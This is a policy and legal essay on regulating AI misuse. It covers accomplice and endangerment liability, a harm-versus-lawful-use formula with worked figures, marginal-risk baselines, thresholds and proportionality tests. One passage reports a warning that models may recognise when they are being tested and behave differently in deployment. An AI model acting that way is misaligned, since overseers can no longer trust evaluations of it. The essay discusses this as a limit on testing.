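The scam kit's main purpose is fraud, so its maker cannot use his customers' choices as an excuse. *Generative AI and criminal law* (Panattoni, 2025) likewise suggests that people who deliberately build and release AI platforms for committing crimes could be liable as accomplices to their users. Tools built to make sexual images without consent, which the UK and the EU have moved to ban, raise the same issue.

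Even the kit might have a few lawful uses. A bank could use the kit's calls to train staff to recognise them. Mill's case for a complete ban assumed that people wanted the poison only for murder, so it doesn't strictly apply to a kit that banks want for training. The core-function test can still apply, because a product can be made for fraud even if a few people use it for something else. Under that test, the bank has a good argument for an exemption, but not for leaving the kit on open sale.

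### A general model that others adapt

The voice model's core function is to produce speech, so the company's position is like a car manufacturer's. Simester and von Hirsch would therefore not hold it responsible for scams unless it did something more. If it published instructions for turning the model into a scam kit, it would be giving advice. If it advertised on a forum for fraudsters, a prosecutor could try to prove that it intended them to use the model.

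But it is much easier to change a model's purpose through further training than to turn a car into a flamethrower. Whoever adapts the voice model for fraud has presumably made a new tool and should be responsible for it. The core-function test would protect the company even if the adaptation took an afternoon and the company knew hundreds of people would do it.

Ferzan thinks the test lets too many people off. If a prisoner hands another inmate a knife, knowing the inmate will stab a guard with it, not wanting the stabbing to happen is a poor excuse. She also quotes Michael Moore, who says no one is morally entitled to send a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes. We have to allow for foreseeable accidents when we decide what to do, so it would be odd if we could ignore foreseeable crimes. Ferzan would ask whether the person took an unjustified risk, given what he knew and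 the reasons he had.

On this approach, the company's position can change over time. When it first published the model, it may have had no reason to expect much fraud. Suppose a year later the police report that gangs rely on the model, and the company could serve nearly all its lawful users from its own servers. Publishing a better version for anyone to download would then be hard to justify, although the core function would still be speech. The disadvantage is that the company must guess which risks a court will later consider unjustified. Ferzan concedes that she has moved the difficult question without solving it. Simester and von Hirsch's test is easier to apply before release.

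In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, Duff distinguishes attacking people from endangering them, which is the wrong the company might be committing. An attacker intends harm and fails if nobody is hurt, whereas someone who endangers others creates a significant risk of harm as a side effect and may be relieved when nothing comes of it. Duff counts a risk as significant if it is a reason not to act, or to take precautions. People who endanger others are typically at fault for not caring enough about them. A scammer attacks the grandparents, while the company may be endangering them. If the company warned banks, tested the model and delayed publication while the banks prepared, it could show that it had taken the danger seriously, and the scammer has no comparable defence.

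Putting the grandparents' savings at risk in this way would probably not be a crime under the general law that Duff describes. English law punished only particular kinds of endangerment. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, included a general offence of reckless endangerment, but only for risks of death or serious injury. Neither system made it a crime to endanger property as such.

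A government could try to fill the gap with a general duty not to make crime too easy for other people. Duff and Marshall see some merit in such a duty but doubt that anyone would know what it required. The company could not tell whether it had to delay the model, add safeguards or withhold it. Sensible legislators therefore write specific rules, such as those on who may have a gun and how they must store it. Panattoni is more wary of using criminal law against companies that lawfully release general AI systems. She warns that fear of new technology may expand punishment, and wants legislators to avoid broad new crimes while still closing gaps in responsibility.

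A government could also leave the model alone and punish the fraud more severely. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, examine a bill then before the Italian parliament. It proposed one to five years in prison for anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-made images, videos or voices of a person without consent, and heavier sentences for other crimes if AI was used to deceive or made the consequences worse. People who need the voice model to speak would lose nothing. But punishment would come only after the grandparents had lost their money, and the law would be little use against a gang in a country that does not cooperate. Fiorinelli and Zucca also object that the bill's vague reference to harm could lead to disproportionate limits on free expression.

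### Keeping a copy and harming no one

The hobbyist's disk is in her desk, not connected to anything. Even if she were the sort of person who might one day use it, Duff's view is that she would endanger others only when she started to act on that disposition. The state needs some other reason to punish her.

The German legal category of "abstract endangerment" may not fit the hobbyist. A driver who is unfit through drink faces up to a year in prison even if the road is empty, and up to five years if he actually puts someone in danger. The driver on the empty road is unfit to drive, and he has taken a chance that somebody might be there. Duff and Marshall contrast him with a driver who is over the legal alcohol limit but knows from tests that she still drives safely. They think it is misleading to say that she endangers anyone, even abstractly. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics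 of the Criminal Law*, gives the example of a law against underage possession of alcohol. Some people below the age limit are mature, and some who possess alcohol will never drink it. The hobbyist is similar, because she is careful and does not use what she has.

Husak's *Overcriminalization* sets four conditions for offences that punish people for creating a risk. The risk must be substantial, and the law must reduce it. The eventual harm must be something the state could punish a person for causing directly. The offender must be culpable to some degree for the harm she risked. A law against selling scam kits can meet these conditions if it makes the kits scarcer. The company could be liable only if it was at least careless about fraud. The hobbyist has created no substantial risk and is not culpable for any fraud, so it seems she should not be punished.

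Husak also discusses a "majoritarian condition", which an offence meets only if more than half of the people who commit it cause harm or create an unjustified risk. A law against possessing the scam kit would meet this condition if most people who keep the kit are scammers, but not if most are collectors and security staff. A law against possessing the general voice model would not meet it, since nearly everyone who has the model uses it lawfully.

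Yet Husak accepts that some laws will have to cover people who know they are safe. One driver crosses the centre line on a bend because he can see that nothing is coming, while another does it blindly and is lucky. Husak sees no reliable way to tell them apart, so he reluctantly accepts a law that punishes both. Ferzan objects that we reject a lower standard of proof because it would convict more innocent people, even though it would also convict more guilty ones. And even if the legislature cannot write an exception for the driver who could see, a court may be able to work out afterwards that he could. This would be harder for the hobbyist, who can show a judge the disk but can hardly prove she never copied it.

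Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner have studied preventive justice, the use of state coercion to prevent future harm rather than respond to past wrongs. Panattoni cites them when she criticises security policies that treat crime as a social risk and criminal law as a way to manage it. Ferzan quotes Ashworth's reasons for not convicting people too early, even when they intend a crime. Early conviction takes away options that may be valuable and harmless, and condemns people even though the crime may never happen. It also denies them the chance to change their minds and gives the police a great deal of power over individuals. These reasons apply more strongly to the hobbyist, who isn't planning a crime.

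Ashworth concludes that many offences of possessing dangerous things are unfair. He makes exceptions for offences that require proof of a further criminal intention, and for those that punish people who fail to keep a dangerous object safe. Under his approach, the hobbyist would be guilty if she meant to use the kit to scam somebody's grandparents by phone, or perhaps if she left it on a server where strangers could find it. If she had no criminal intention, keeping the kit in a locked drawer should be enough to avoid guilt.

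Ferzan would not punish even a man who has bought burglar's tools and intends to use them, because he can still decide not to, but she would let the state stop him. As with self-defence, other people may act on his present intention, and he has no standing to complain. So a government could cut off a would-be scammer's access to the voice model without convicting him of anything. This does not justify taking the hobbyist's disk, because she has given nobody reason to think she will attack them. If the state took it because she might be tempted one day, it would be treating her like a child, as Simester and von Hirsch say of laws that forbid harmless conduct to protect people from their own later choices.

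### The case for punishing the hobbyist anyway

Tadros's argument for punishing even a safe gun owner, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, supports punishing the hobbyist. She could easily do without the kit, and excusing her would encourage careless collectors to keep copies too. Scammers caught with the kit could also claim to be collectors.

The argument is weaker in her case because a leaked scam kit costs people money, and rarely their lives. If the disk instead held a model that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, a single leak could kill thousands of people, yet she would enjoy owning it no more than she enjoys the kit. It would then be much harder for her to insist on an exemption.

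Under Duff's argument about speed limits, the state could also convict her for breaking a justified safety rule. Duff and Marshall explain why the state would need a rule rather than advice. Many drivers overestimate their skill, and even conscientious ones disagree about what is safe, so a limit that applied only to people who considered themselves unsafe would be useless. The same is probably true of people who store dangerous software.

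Expert drivers could be allowed to take a test to earn an exemption from the rules. If the state paid for the test, other citizens could ask why they should fund it. If the drivers paid, the rich could buy their way out of the rules. Licences for people who keep dangerous software would raise the same problem of who should pay.

Under this scheme, the court would convict the hobbyist of breaking a rule, not of endangering anyone. Duff and Marshall would require proof that she at least should have known she was breaking it, and her sentence should not reflect a danger unless a prosecutor proved that she had created one. A modest fine for keeping the kit without a licence would suit that offence much better than a prison term.

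Simester and von Hirsch offer another reason for safe people to obey such rules. Drivers rely on each other to keep to the speed limit, so a skilled driver who ignores it may become dangerous because other drivers don't expect her to speed. Ferzan points out that this reason does not apply to every rule. For example, the hobbyist's possession of her disk does not make anyone else's conduct more dangerous.

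### Where the theories disagree

All these theories allow a government to act against the kit maker, though they disagree about what would count in his defence. Mill's ground for a ban would disappear if the maker could show that most of his customers were banks, but Ferzan would still ask why he had not sold the kit only to banks.

The disagreement about the company is partly over who should bear the uncertainty. Under the core-function test, the company knows its legal position before it publishes, and victims bear the losses if criminals find the model unexpectedly useful. If a court instead asks whether the risk was justified, victims get more protection, but a cautious company may withhold a model that would have done far more good than harm. A specific rule could reduce the uncertainty for both sides, but legislators would have to write it early enough, and they know less about the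 model than the company does.

More evidence would help with the company, since it could show how many scams the model makes possible and how many people depend on it, but it would not settle the dispute about the hobbyist. If everyone agreed that excusing careful collectors would lead to one more death every year, then on Tadros's argument that could be reason enough to punish her, since she would have to give up so little. Ferzan would reply that the death would result from somebody else's carelessness or crime, and that the state may not try to influence other people's behavior by punishing a woman who has imposed no risk on anyone.

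## Formulas and thresholds for weighing harm against lawful use

Governments deciding whether to restrict an AI model usually have only rough guesses about how many people will misuse it, how much damage those people will do, and what everyone else will lose if access gets harder. Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for combining these guesses and a way to check whether the model is the right place to intervene.

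### The Misuse Chain

The Misuse Chain divides a misuse of AI into three stages: someone gets the capabilities needed to cause harm, the misuse reaches its victims, and society responds. If students use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate, the provider could have blocked such pictures, a social network can find and delete them, and the police can prosecute whoever made them. Of these measures, only the provider's block restricts the AI capability.

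Even when the aim is to prevent misuse before it happens, the AI model may not be the best thing to restrict. A person who knows how to make a poison still needs the ingredients and somewhere to make it. The 2025 journal version of the paper, which Anderljung and Hazell wrote with Moritz von Knebel, mentions screening by companies that make DNA to order. Such a company can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whether the customer got it from a chatbot or a textbook.

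Measures at the later stages have often worked well. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. US law lets credit card holders challenge unauthorised charges above 50 dollars, which gives banks a reason to invest in preventing fraud. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them how the comments were produced. The federal government's comment site now has a test to keep out bots, a measure that did not require withdrawing GPT-2.

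Later measures also tend to affect fewer innocent people, because whoever applies them knows more. A model's developer sees a request for a friendly email about an unpaid invoice, while an email provider may see that the same message went to 4,000 strangers from an address created that morning. Anderljung and Hazell would therefore normally prefer to limit the harm or punish the culprit. They give three conditions that favour restricting a capability instead: measures at the other stages don't work well enough, the harm from misuse is large, and the capability can be restricted without affecting most lawful use.

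The paper's abstract joins these conditions with "and", which suggests that all three must hold. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary for a general audience, Anderljung and Hazell write that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of them hold. The looser version fits their examples better, because a tool like DeepNude has so little lawful use to protect that the restriction's precision hardly matters.

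### The formula

The formula multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of lawful use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of lawful uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a lawful use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares what the restriction does to each:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of lawful uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught lawful use)

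If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the lawful value it destroys.

Suppose people use a model lawfully a million times a year, with each use worth 10 dollars, and misuse it 100 times, at an average cost to victims of 20,000 dollars. Lawful use is worth 10 million dollars and misuse costs 2 million, so the Value Ratio is 0.2. The provider adds a filter that catches 80 per cent of misuses and removes 90 per cent of the harm from those it catches. It also wrongly blocks 2 per cent of lawful uses, which lose all their value. The Targetedness Ratio is 80/2 × 0.9/1, or 36, and multiplying it by the Value Ratio gives 7.2.

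The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Restriction | Harm prevented (dollars) | Lawful value lost (dollars) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter wrongly blocks 2% of lawful uses | 1,440,000 | 200,000 | 7.2 |
| Filter wrongly blocks 20% | 1,440,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.72 |
| Filter wrongly blocks 2%, but three quarters of the misusers it stops switch to another model | 360,000 | 200,000 | 1.8 |
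| Complete ban, with nobody switching | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.2 |

The filter's benefits equal its harms when it wrongly blocks 14.4 per cent of lawful uses. If three quarters of the misusers switch, that threshold falls to 3.6 per cent. A complete ban blocks lawful users and misusers alike, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and it has a net benefit only if misuse does more harm than lawful use does good.

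Readers should use the equation in the 2023 paper, because the accompanying text inverts the Targetedness Ratio. The text defines the ratio as the percentage fall in the value of lawful use divided by the percentage fall in harm. For the first filter that is 2/72, which gives a final result of about 0.006. By this definition, a less precise filter that blocked 20 per cent of lawful uses would score ten times higher.

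Even with the correct version, a government that picked the filter with the highest ratio could choose the wrong one. A very cautious filter that catches only 10 per cent of misuses and wrongly blocks one lawful use in a thousand would score 18, far above the first filter's 7.2. But it would prevent only 180,000 dollars of harm at a cost of 10,000, a net gain of 170,000 dollars, compared with 1.24 million for the first filter. The government should also subtract the cost of building and running the filter, which the equation omits.

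Averages can mislead when a few misusers cause most of the damage. Perhaps one skilled attacker causes 1.9 million of the 2 million dollars in damage and the other 99 misusers share the rest. If the filter stops 80 of those 99 and misses the skilled attacker, it still catches 80 per cent of misuses, but its score falls from 7.2 to about 0.36.

The number of misuses is usually the least certain figure. Experiments can measure how often a filter blocks innocent requests, but most criminals do not report what they used. If the true number of misuses were 1,000 instead of 100, every result in the table would be ten times higher, and even the complete ban would do more good than harm. I would trust the formula much more to compare two filters for the same model, where the unknown number affects both equally, than to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

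### Toxins, images and phishing

Anderljung and Hazell discuss three kinds of misuse without putting numbers into the formula. The first is using a drug-discovery model to find poisons, which two researchers showed was possible in 2021. Running on a six-year-old laptop, the model listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. It is hard to protect everyone from a chemical attack, and punishment comes too late for the victims. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour keeping such models on their owners' servers, filtering out the most toxic results, and letting people who work on antidotes apply for access. They concede that some groups could train their own model, and think controls on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter even more.

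They are less enthusiastic about filters on requests for images. A filter may miss a request that describes a violent picture in innocent words, yet block one for a swimmer doing the breaststroke. They expect many more false alarms than correct ones. They would rather have the generator put an invisible mark in every image, so that social networks can recognise fakes and label them or take them down. The mark does not stop anyone from making a picture, and lawful users lose almost nothing.

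Spear phishing, in which a scammer tailors a message to one victim, is even harder to block because the message may look just like honest marketing. Anderljung and Hazell suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating accounts that make them repeatedly. They also hope for tools that recognise AI-written text, but a classifier OpenAI had released by 2023 caught only 26 per cent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. A filter that distinguished misuse from lawful use with the same accuracy would score 0.52 in the worked example.

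### Marginal risk

When misusers can switch to another model, restricting one model prevents only the harm that model would have added, which is called its marginal risk. For example, if a burglar can find lock-picking instructions with a search engine, making a chatbot withhold them does little to prevent burglaries. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends paying attention to marginal risk so that restrictions stay proportionate to the danger.

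*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to quantify marginal risk. Analysts break a scenario into parts, such as how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed, and use historical frequencies, incident reports and experts to estimate each part for a world without language models. They then repeat the estimates with language models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that analysts should express this difference in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

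The result depends heavily on the baseline chosen to represent the world without the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that developers use, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own last model and a competitor's current one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

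Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each adds 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before. After the tenth, the risk is about 63 per cent higher than it was before the first release, because 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound in this way even when each release seems acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy to approve open-weight models by comparing each with the one before it.

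A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the gradual increase in risk that a moving baseline permits "risk creep", but points out that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline can also make a restriction look more useful than it is. If a government bans the tenth model because total risk has risen by 63 per cent, the other nine remain available, so the ban prevents only the last small increase.

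A government needs both baselines. The fixed one can show that the total has become unacceptable and calls for action across the whole market. The moving one helps predict whether restricting a single model would achieve much. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to compare an open-weight release with existing tools and to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a lower threshold.

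The baseline for measuring marginal risk should also include better defences, which can reduce that risk even as models improve. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recommends predicting how defenders will respond, since they may use the same models. It also warns against assuming that a closed model is safe. If people can trick the closed version into helping them cause harm, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

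### When everyone points to everyone else

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six companies had safety policies that considered competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might lower their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

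Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about each other's models to make this judgement. They also argue that lowering the safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know that the rival's model will help them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist may just try the most famous chatbot, in which case its safeguards matter even if a less restricted model exists.

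They also observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk cannot be very small. That does not follow, since ten companies selling near-identical models might each add almost nothing. But the post also objects that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and the arithmetic supports that objection.

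Suppose four companies have equally capable models, each with the users and misusers in the worked example, and are considering a filter that wrongly blocks 5 per cent of lawful uses. If one company adopts the filter alone and three quarters of the misusers it stops go elsewhere, it prevents 360,000 dollars of harm and costs its users 500,000 dollars. Each company can therefore justifiably decline to adopt it alone. If all four adopt it and misusers have no other model to use, each filter prevents 1.44 million dollars of harm at the same cost. This is a good reason for a government to require the filter even though no company should adopt it voluntarily, but the reason is much weaker if misusers can download a fifth model from abroad.

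The example assumes that lawful users who get blocked stay blocked. If they can switch providers as easily as criminals can, they lose less from a filter adopted by one company, but still lose the full amount under a rule covering every company. Some lawful users, such as hospitals, are probably slower to switch than criminals because they have to deal with contracts and data protection checks.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

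A law cannot require officials to redo these calculations for every model, so it needs a threshold at which a duty or restriction applies.

The simplest thresholds use compute, the amount of calculation that went into training the model. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, and it is hard to dispute afterwards. But compute is a poor guide to danger. The drug-discovery model that listed 40,000 toxins ran on an old laptop. Bengio and colleagues also report that developers increasingly improve models after their initial training, or by letting them calculate for longer before they answer.

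Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do. A company might promise, for example, that if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, it will add stronger security and monitor use in real time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that AI developers mostly use these thresholds to decide which risks to accept, whereas other industries usually start with an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. Crossing a threshold has only the consequences the rule specifies, which may fall short of a permanent ban. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's scheme, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, when a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards and security controls meet a set standard.

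Capability thresholds require good tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model may then appear harmless in testing and behave differently in use. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. That is sensible for a company, but a government that bans models on the same basis would be punishing developers because the tests are weak.

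A risk threshold directly sets the maximum acceptable danger. For example, it might bar any release that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing a thousand people by more than one in 100,000. It can also account for factors that a capability test misses. Tse and colleagues consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is less dangerous in a country whose hospitals install patches quickly. Tse and colleagues also think that, because developers cannot monitor users of an open-weight model or withdraw access to it, such a model should reach a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

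Nobody can measure a chance of one in 100,000 for an attack that has never happened. A developer who wants to release a model can find experts who give a lower estimate, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Governments could use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and capability to decide which safeguards those models need. Risk estimates are still useful for explaining the choice of capability threshold and for changing it when defences improve.

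Thresholds also go out of date. Tse and colleagues propose the strictest checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well behind. As open-weight developers keep catching up, a model that would have needed the strictest checks in spring might need much lighter checks by winter, even though it could do just as much damage.

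### When nobody knows the odds

Suppose publishing a biology model would bring medical research worth $1 billion, but might also help someone start a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The research is worth more than the expected damage if the chance of that pandemic is below one in 10,000. One expert puts the chance at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, and neither has much evidence.

Expected-value reasoning multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, even when the probabilities are guesses. If a government trusts both experts equally, it should act as if the chance were about one in 2,000. The expected cost of publication is then 5 billion dollars, so the government should stop it. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on the first expert's estimate. If the second expert is right, the government has given up a billion dollars of research to avoid an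 expected loss of 10 million.

The precautionary principle is another approach. Under its mild form, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Someone who reasons by expected value can accept that. The strong form forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, which the biology model's developer could not do.

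The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. Publishing a biology model might help a terrorist, but withholding it might delay a vaccine in the next natural pandemic, so nobody can show that either choice is safe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They can picture a terrorist with a chatbot much more easily than the patients who die because a laboratory found a treatment two years later than it could have.

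This defeats the strong principle as a general rule, but Sunstein accepts that special caution about catastrophes can be justified. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, draws on John Rawls to argue that choosing the option with the least bad worst case is reasonable if there are no reliable probabilities, the other options could turn out unacceptably badly, and the decision-maker cares relatively little about what could be gained beyond the cautious option. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could stop a new technology by making up a horror story about it.

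The biology model could meet these conditions if vetted laboratories kept access to it, because most of the medical benefit would remain and the public would lose little by not having the weights. Without such access, restricting the model might itself lead to a disaster, so avoiding the worst case would no longer be such a clear reason to restrict it. The case for precaution is also weak for a model that finds software flaws if withholding it would leave hospitals open to attackers with similar tools. A government should therefore work out the mildest restriction that would work before it decides whether to be precautionary, because what people lose through caution depends on how the model is restricted.

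Irreversibility is a reason for delay on either approach. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* acknowledges that the most advanced models may have unfamiliar risks, and that an open model may be impossible to withdraw once someone discovers them. A government can still allow publication after a six-month delay, but it cannot reverse a release it has already allowed. Waiting has drawbacks too, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. An expiry date would help, since officials would have to show that a restriction is still useful before renewing it.

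### What the sums leave out

Suppose an app makes nude pictures of one woman. Five thousand strangers would each pay 10 dollars for a picture, and she would suffer harm that an economist values at 20,000 dollars. The pictures are worth 50,000 dollars to the strangers, so the Value Ratio is 0.4 and a ban fails the test. Most people would say this result is wrong. The strangers have no claim to compensation for losing the pictures, and their enjoyment shouldn't count against her at all.

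The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which defeat the ordinary argument that a policy would make people better off overall. On that view, the woman does not have to show that her suffering exceeds the strangers' pleasure. Likewise, a government that blocks a man's questions about his religion because a few extremists ask similar ones needs a better justification than a favourable ratio. But few rights can be completely immune from trade-offs. If privacy never gave way to anything, a provider could not even scan for requests for help building a biological weapon.

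Privacy is especially easy to leave out. Logging blocks no lawful use, so the formula counts no harm from it unless someone assigns a value to the loss of privacy. This may be why logging looks so favorable in Anderljung and Hazell's cases, though they acknowledge that interventions can threaten privacy.

Totals also don't show how losses are distributed. The filter in the first row of the table wrongly blocks 20,000 lawful uses. If they belong to 20,000 different people, each loses one answer and probably rephrases the question. If they all belong to 40 small security firms, each firm loses 500 and some may close. The formula gives 7.2 in both cases. It also gives the same result whether the 2 million dollars of harm falls on banks or on pensioners, although the pensioners will find it much harder to recover.

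Measuring value by what people would pay makes this worse, because rich people can pay more. A bank might offer thousands of dollars for an answer that a rural clinic needs just as badly but cannot afford. The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide to judging public spending, lets analysts count a pound as worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. A government could weight the benefits of AI in the same way, but somebody would have to decide how much more a poor person's pound should count.

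Somebody also has to decide how much privacy and liberty are worth, and one approach is to observe what people choose. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers one of two gift cards and offered to swap it for the other. One card was worth 10 dollars and anonymous, while the other was worth 12 dollars but let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the 12-dollar card swapped it for the anonymous one. If people value their privacy so differently depending on which card they get first, their choices cannot supply a single price for the formula.

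Polls can also give conflicting evidence of how much the public values privacy, and a government could cite either result as proof. In February 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether Apple should unlock the phone, 51 per cent said it should and 38 per cent said it should not. Days later, Reuters and Ipsos asked about Apple's decision to oppose a court order to help, and 46 per cent agreed with Apple while 35 per cent disagreed.

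Surveys that ask whether AI worries people, or whether it is developing too fast, are even less useful, because they do not measure what people would give up to slow it down. A better survey would make people choose between specific packages, such as a chatbot that keeps no records and one that keeps them for a year but helps the police catch a stated number of scammers. The answers would at least show how much people would give up for a given amount of protection, and a government could compare that with what its officials had assumed.

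Even a perfect survey would mostly record the views of people who lose little from restrictions. Few respondents will ever test a network's security or hide from a violent husband. If 90 per cent of them would let a provider keep everyone's questions for a year, that does not settle what the provider may do with the questions of a woman hiding from her husband.

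## The tests that courts and statutes apply

If a law made AI providers keep everyone's questions for a year, a woman hiding from her husband could challenge it in court even if 90 per cent of voters supported it. In most of Europe, judges would ask whether the law was proportionate, meaning whether the government had a good enough reason to limit her rights as much as it did. American judges would first ask which right the law restricted and how, because that determines how strong the government's reason must be.

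### Proportionality step by step

In Europe, the two documents that matter most are the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Convention binds 46 countries, and a court in Strasbourg enforces it. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Both allow governments to limit privacy and free expression, but only through a law and for an accepted purpose such as public safety.

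Suppose a country requires AI providers to scan every prompt for requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, and to report suspicious ones to the police. A court would first check that the law has a legitimate aim, and preventing mass murder is one.

The court then asks whether the measure is suitable, meaning that it helps achieve its aim. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014) explains that an unsuitable measure obstructs one principle without promoting the other, so a court can strike it down without setting back either. The scanning duty would probably pass because it could catch some careless would-be poisoners, even though a careful terrorist could avoid it by running a downloaded model where no provider sees the prompts.

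A suitable measure must also be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work equally well. Providers could instead train their models to refuse these requests, or block the answers without telling the police. The government might reply that someone who is refused can try elsewhere, whereas a report lets the police find them. Governments can often argue that the milder measure works slightly less well, so many hard cases reach the last step.

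*Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* describes the balancing step as a test of whether the burden on a right is proportional to the benefit. If the police could find a stolen painting only by searching every home in the country, the searches would be suitable and necessary, but a court should still forbid them.

Courts do not always apply the proportionality test step by step. The European Court of Human Rights often asks only whether a limit met a "pressing social need", and it leaves national governments some latitude in answering. The EU's Court of Justice can reject a limit without weighing its benefits against its harms, because the EU Charter forbids any limit that destroys the essence of a right. In 2015 it held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications would destroy the essence of the right to privacy. In 2020 it let governments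 order automated analysis of traffic and location data, but only during a serious threat to national security and with independent review. If the court treated AI prompts like private messages, a law requiring companies to give them all to the police would probably fail without any weighing. Automatic scanning that reports only suspicious prompts would be a closer case.

### Alexy's weight formula

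The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) tries to show in *On Balancing and Subsumption* that judges can weigh competing rights and principles rationally. He starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He grades both the harm and the importance as light, moderate or serious.

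His examples come from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court thought that making tobacco companies print health warnings interfered only lightly with their freedom to do business, while the health risks of smoking were great, so the requirement was obviously justified. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference.

In another case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages. The constitutional court considered damages a serious interference with free expression because they might make the magazine's writers more timid. It ruled out damages for "born Murderer", which was part of a series of jokes that also called Germany's president a "born Citizen" and was a moderate injury at most. It allowed damages for "cripple" because that insult was humiliating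 and therefore a serious injury.

Alexy's weight formula turns this reasoning into arithmetic:

Weight of the right = (I × W × R for the right) ÷ (I × W × R for the competing aim)

I stands for intensity, which is how badly the measure would damage the right, or how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. W is the abstract weight of each principle, apart from the facts of the case. Alexy gives life more abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes. I and W are each 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious or high. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. It is 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the right outweighs the aim and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure stands. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, which leaves the choice to the legislature.

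Suppose the scanning law makes providers store every prompt so that their staff can check it. A judge might call this a serious interference with privacy (4), give privacy a moderate abstract weight (2), and be certain that the interference will happen (1). A biological attack would be a serious loss of life (4), and life has a high abstract weight (4). But because there are so many ways around the scan, the claim that it would prevent an attack may rate only as "not evidently false" (1/4). Multiplying the scores gives 8 for privacy and 4 for life. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so privacy outweighs life in this case and the storage duty fails.

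| Version of the duty | Evidence that it prevents attacks | Privacy | Life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider stores all prompts and staff can read them | Not evidently false | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 2: fails |
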